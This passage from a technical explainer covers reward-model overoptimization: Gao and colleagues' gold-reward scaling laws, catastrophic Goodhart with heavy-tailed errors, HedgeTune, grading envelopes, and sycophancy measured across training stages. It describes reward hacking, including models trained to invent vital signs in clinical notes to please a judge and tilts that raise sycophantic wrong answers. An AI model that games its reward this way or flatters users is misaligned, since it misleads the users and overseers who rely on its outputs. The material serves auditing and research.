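The scores alone don't reveal the fall. Someone has to supply the last column by grading the selected responses to a better standard.

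### Experiments with a gold reward model

Human grades for thousands of selected responses are expensive, so in 2022 Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard in place of human graders. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it and trained "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised an instruction-tuned GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using best-of-n or PPO, and tracked the gold score.

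With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, they fitted these curves:

best-of-n: gold score = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the proxy. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and at d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so their gold scores started to fall at a larger d. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

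Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach its peak gold score, and far more to decline from it. Best-of-n's divergence grows only with log n, while PPO's grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. A language model can also move a long way from its base without changing either the gold score or the proxy score. Plotting the gold score against the proxy score made the two methods look much more alike, though reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between the scores and reached a higher gold peak. It is therefore better to compare tilted samples with a trained policy at equal average reward-model score than at equal KL divergence.

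Most of these PPO runs had no KL penalty. Adding one had about the same effect as stopping the run early and did not improve the gold score at a given divergence. The researchers warn that this result may depend heavily on training settings.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the sampling half of this work with newer models and studied how much the amount of comparison data matters. They used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. For each of 128 prompts, they drew 8,192 responses from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, then applied best-of-n and the exponential tilt to those responses.

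The highest achievable gold score grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) only from 2.83 to 3.55. √(log M) fitted significantly better than log M for the two larger proxies, and about as well for the smallest.

Their theory explains the shape. It assumes that the qualities of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Under this assumption, a policy within K nats of the base model can raise average quality by at most σ√(2K), which is what a tilt by true quality would achieve. But M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. If a share p of all responses are possible answers to the prompt, any use of the comparisons can gain at most σ√(2 · log(1 + 2pM)). Once K is well above log(pM), a stronger tilt can gain little more from the data and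 mostly risks selecting for the reward model's errors.

Nobody knows p for a real reward model, so the theory doesn't give an auditor a safe value of n or β. It does suggest that strong tilts deserve more suspicion when the reward model was trained on few comparisons. Aouad and colleagues didn't train any policies, and they leave tests with human preferences to future work.

### Heavy-tailed errors

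In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) conclude that whether a KL penalty protects against errors in the reward depends on how quickly large errors become rare. Roughly, a distribution has a light tail if extreme values become rare at least exponentially fast, as in a normal distribution, and a heavy tail if they become rare more slowly.

If the reward model's error is light-tailed, the optimal policy reaches arbitrarily high utility as the penalty weakens. But some policies get arbitrarily high reward with no more utility than the base model when the error is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

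The KL penalty can fail if, for example, the chance of a score above t is 1/t² and very high scores are pure error. Responses that score above 1,000 then make up a millionth of the base model's output. A policy could move 1% of its output to these responses and leave the other 99% as it was, so average quality would barely change. The average reward would rise by about 10 points or more, with a KL divergence from the base model of only 0.08 nats. With a threshold of one million, the gain would be at least 10,000 points and the divergence 0.22 nats. If scores were normally distributed, moving 1% of the output above 10 standard deviations would raise the average reward by only about 0.1 standard deviations, with a divergence of 0.48 nats.

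With a heavy tail like this one, the average of exp(r/β) is infinite for every β, so Z is infinite and there is no reward-tilted distribution to sample from.

A real reward model that reads texts of limited length has a highest possible score, so its tail matters only over the range of scores that a search or a training run can reach. Kwa and colleagues adapted a discrete optimisation method to measure the tails of reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error. They worry that future sources of reward may have heavy-tailed error, because heavy tails are common in other applications.

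Light tails don't make every strong tilt safe either, because the guarantee applies only in the limit as the penalty approaches zero. In the example with broken texts, no error exceeds 6 points, yet the tilt at β = 0.5 has an average quality of −1.2. Quality recovers when β falls below about 0.15 and ordinary responses again outweigh the broken ones. The tilt then relies on responses about 6.6 standard deviations better than average, which the base model writes about once in 50 billion attempts.

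### Finding the peak

Khalaf and colleagues study how true reward changes as selection gets stronger. According to their Theorem 1, which covers best-of-n, Best-of-Poisson and exponential tilts, true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. They describe reward hacking as inevitable, but the theorem also allows true reward to rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then rise.

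The theorem is stated for any bounded true reward, but it doesn't hold that generally. In the example with broken texts, average quality rises, falls until n reaches several hundred, and then rises again as batches begin to contain ordinary responses that score above 4. At n = 100,000 it is about 4. Capping quality at 6 makes it bounded and changes almost nothing. For best-of-n and the exponential tilt, average quality changes direction at most once as the tilt strengthens if the average quality of responses at each score changes direction at most once as the score rises. An auditor can't assume this condition holds, so a good result at a strong tilt doesn't rule out poor results at milder ones.

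Khalaf and colleagues propose HedgeTune to find the peak. It needs a set of responses with both reward-model scores and true rewards. For a tilt by score quantile, true reward peaks where its covariance with the quantile, measured under the tilted distribution, reaches zero. This is the earlier covariance rule for traits, with true reward as the trait.

They tested it with small proxy reward models of 44 million parameters, trained on between 10,000 and 80,000 preferences from a gold reward model. They used 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Where true reward rose and then fell, tuning n or β reached the peak and avoided the fall. Where the proxy disagreed with the gold model throughout, the best setting was no tilt. In a separate simulation, where the proxy was wrong only about the top 5% of responses to a single prompt, soft best-of-n with a tuned β did about 10% better than ordinary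 best-of-n from n ≈ 50 onwards.

### Which responses to grade

HedgeTune and similar methods depend on which responses someone grades. If broken texts made up one in 10,000 base-model responses, a graded sample of 100 would almost certainly contain none, and the reward model would look accurate.

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, study this problem for a developer who grades a few responses, corrects the reward, and then trains against the corrected version. Let h be the true reward and r the corrected one. The regret is how far the tilt by r falls short of the tilt by h on the KL-penalised objective, scored with h. With β converted to the convention used here, they prove that

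regret ≤ C · Var(h − r) / (2β)

The variance is taken over the distribution that the graded responses come from. C is the largest factor by which any tilt between the tilt by r and the tilt by h makes a response more likely than it is in that distribution. If the developer grades base-model responses, and one of these tilts raises a response's probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10, C is at least 1,000.

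They then assume that h and r both lie within a known distance of the original reward. For each response, they take the highest probability it would have under a tilt by any reward within that distance, then rescale these values to sum to one. The resulting distribution, which they call the envelope, gives the smallest possible worst-case C. One can sample from it by drawing from a model optimised against the original reward and accepting its less probable responses more often than its most probable ones.

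In the first experiment, Qwen3-4B wrote clinical notes from transcripts of doctor–patient conversations, and a larger Qwen3 model judged how complete the notes were. This judge overrated notes with invented vital signs. The researchers rewrote its scoring rubric using eight graded notes, then trained Qwen3-4B against the new rubric with DPO.

| | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality, from 0 to 1 |
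|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Trained after grading base-model notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Trained after grading envelope notes | 1.0% | 0.658 |

The envelope avoided the damage but barely improved on the untrained model. GPT-5.6 Terra supplied the quality grades in place of physicians.

The second experiment tested sycophancy. A Qwen model answered trivia questions after the user had stated a wrong belief, and gave the wrong answer 3.1% of the time. Tilting it at β = 0.25 with a judge told to reward agreement raised this to 37.7%. The researchers then replaced the judge's score with the truth for every answer they had graded. The error rate stayed above 33% after 256 draws from the base model, because nearly all of those draws were correct answers, but fell to 2.1% after 256 draws from the envelope.

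This demonstration is clean but artificial, with two possible answers per question and tilts calculated exactly. Dandapanthula and colleagues also acknowledge that one usually can't verify the assumption about distance. For an audit, the simpler lesson is to reserve some of the grading for responses with large weights under a strong tilt, including some that are not at the very top.

### Plotting a trait against tilt strength

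Recall that a tilt multiplies the odds of a trait by m1/m0, the ratio of the average weights of responses with and without it. The derivative of log m1 with respect to 1/β is the average reward, under the tilted distribution, of the responses with the trait. The same holds for m0 and the other responses. If one plots the logarithm of the trait's odds against 1/β, the slope at each point is therefore

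(average reward of tilted responses with the trait) − (average reward of tilted responses without it)

If a trait adds a constant c to the score of otherwise similar responses, the plot is a straight line with slope c. If the effect comes from a few overestimated responses, the plot is flat or falling at first and then climbs steeply.

In the next table, numbered steps add 0.5 points to any response. Exclamation marks subtract 0.5 points from 98% of the responses that contain them but add 4 points to the other 2%, which the reward model overrates. Each entry is the factor by which the tilt multiplies a trait's odds.

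| Trait | β = 4 | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered steps | × 1.13 | × 1.28 | × 1.65 | × 2.72 |
| Exclamation marks | × 0.92 | × 0.91 | × 1.69 | × 60 |

At β = 1 the two traits look the same. An auditor who reported only that setting would describe a mild, general preference for exclamation marks, even though the reward model gives lower scores to nearly all responses that contain them.

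An audit should therefore report each trait over a range of tilts. The same plot should show the effective sample size, since the steep part of a curve may depend on three or four responses. Removing the responses with the largest weights and recalculating also helps. Without the overrated 2%, the factor for exclamation marks at β = 1 would be 0.61.

The shape of the curve doesn't show whether the reward model is wrong. A few excellent responses that deserve their high scores also produce a steep climb, and a straight line may reflect a stable preference for padding. Plotting graded quality against the same axis helps distinguish these cases.

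### Why training may end somewhere else

Even a perfect sample from the tilted distribution only describes where KL-penalised training would end if it fully succeeded.

PPO and GRPO learn only from responses sampled from the current policy, so a run with a few million responses will probably never find a text with a probability of one in a billion under the base model, however highly it would score. A milder tilt, matched to the average score the run is likely to reach, may therefore predict the trained policy better than the tilt set by the training β.

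The tilted distribution also treats each prompt separately, whereas a network uses the same weights for all of them. Suppose a base model uses bullet points 20% of the time on every prompt. The reward triples the odds of bullet points on the 90% of prompts that need a long answer, and cuts them to a third on the 10% that ask for a single fact, so the tilted rates are 42.9% and 7.7%. A network limited to one rate for all prompts would do best at 37.6%, because its log-odds would be the average of the tilted log-odds across prompts. The overall forecast of 39.3% would be nearly right, but on the single-fact prompts the network would use bullet points more often than the base model, when the forecast was less often. Real networks can tell such prompts apart, though not perfectly.

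Many training runs combine a reward model with other rewards, such as rewards for correct mathematics or brevity. An auditor who has all of these rewards can add them up before calculating the weights. With the reward model alone, the auditor could overestimate a trait that another reward suppresses.

Some developers also train in rounds and reset the reference model to the latest policy each time. If every round reaches its optimum with the same reward model and the same β, the weights multiply, and k rounds give

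π0(y|x) · exp(k · r(x, y)/β), rescaled to add up to one

This is a single tilt with coefficient β/k. Four rounds at β = 1 would therefore raise the probability of the odd praise in the earlier four-response example to 99.2%, while a forecast based on one round would give 11.7%.

Fitting a new reward model before each round could help. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a total distance d into k such rounds would raise the final gold score by b · d · log k. They assume that a and b stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up, but they tested neither assumption.

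### Best-of-n, benchmarks and PPO

Malik and colleagues compared reward models' benchmark scores with their performance when used for selection and for training. For selection, they tested 113 reward models on RewardBench 2, then used each one to choose the best of 16 responses from an instruction-tuned Tülu 3 8B model on seven tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and following instructions. The benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the best-of-16 results.

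The benchmark predicted results much less well across PPO runs with 17 reward models. It could identify poor reward models, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. Some of the highest-scoring models did badly in PPO, including the Llama-based ones described earlier, which had beaten every Tülu-based reward model at best-of-16. Results also dropped when a reward model's training prompts differed from those in the PPO run. Lowering β from 0.05 to 0.0325 did not close the gap, and other benchmarks had the same weakness.

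This may be partly because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, while PPO also depends on their size. Malik and colleagues cite a finding by Razin and colleagues that the spread of a reward model's scores over a policy's responses affects training, separately from the model's accuracy.

These tests measured skills, so they aren't direct evidence of how well selection predicts a habit such as flattery. The trait comparisons in earlier sections were not reassuring. Repeating a false attribution became less common in best-of-n samples but more common when Anthropic trained Claude 2 with the same reward model, and repeated training made bold type common when it had been almost absent at the start. A short training run is a useful check on any forecast from samples. At each saved checkpoint, one can compare the trait's frequency with its frequency in a tilted sample that has the same average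 score.

### Sycophancy at each stage of training

A change during training can also come from a stage that involves no reward model. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy at each stage for three open models whose developers had released the intermediate checkpoints: SmolLM3 3B, Olmo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B. They used three tests:

- SycEval measures how often a model gives up a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question when the user objects.
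- The Perez test measures how often a model sides with the user's stated opinion when it has two options, so a score of 50% is neutral.
- ELEPHANT is the test of social sycophancy from Cheng and colleagues, described earlier.

| Test | Model | Raw pretrained | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
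| | Olmo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Perez | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | Olmo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | Olmo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Supervised fine-tuning generally brought the largest increase on ELEPHANT. On SycEval, however, all three models scored lower after fine-tuning than they had as raw pretrained models, although SmolLM3 had dropped to 24.5% at an intermediate stage and fine-tuning more than doubled that. On the Perez test, the largest increase came from fine-tuning for Tülu 3, from the intermediate stage for SmolLM3, and from a final stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards for Olmo 3.

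Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that it is probably not the main cause of sycophancy, emphasising that the fine-tuned models already scored at least 92% as high as the preference-trained models. That figure may understate the effect of preference training, because a neutral model would already score 50% on the Perez test. Percentage points also understate changes near the top of the scale. For Tülu 3 on the Perez test, fine-tuning multiplied the odds of agreement by about 2.2 and preference training by about 2.1. But on ELEPHANT, fine-tuning multiplied Tülu 3's odds by 3.2 and preference training left them almost unchanged.

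The researchers also looked for sycophancy in the training data, using a direction in each model's activations that separates agreeing from disagreeing answers. Fine-tuning data and preference data had similar average values on this measure, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples. This difference doesn't show which stage had more influence, because one preference pair may change a model more or less than one fine-tuning example. In all three families, the preferred responses had higher values than the rejected ones, so the preference data favoured sycophancy to some extent.

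This is good evidence that preference training doesn't cause all sycophancy, at least in small open models, but it is only indirect evidence about reward models. The preference stage in all three families used DPO or a similar method, with no separate reward model, and Yang and colleagues did not use one to tilt or select responses. Much of the fine-tuning data came from frontier models that had already been through preference training, so reward models may have shaped the demonstrations, but the study can't show whether they did.

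For an audit, the results mainly affect which base model to use. The raw pretrained Tülu 3 scores 47.5% on ELEPHANT and the fine-tuned version 74.5%, so an auditor who samples from the raw model starts from the wrong rate. The risk with the fine-tuned model is different. If the reward model neither favors nor penalizes social sycophancy, the rate would stay near 74.5%, and an auditor comparing tilted and untilted samples would see almost no change, even though the model is already very sycophantic.
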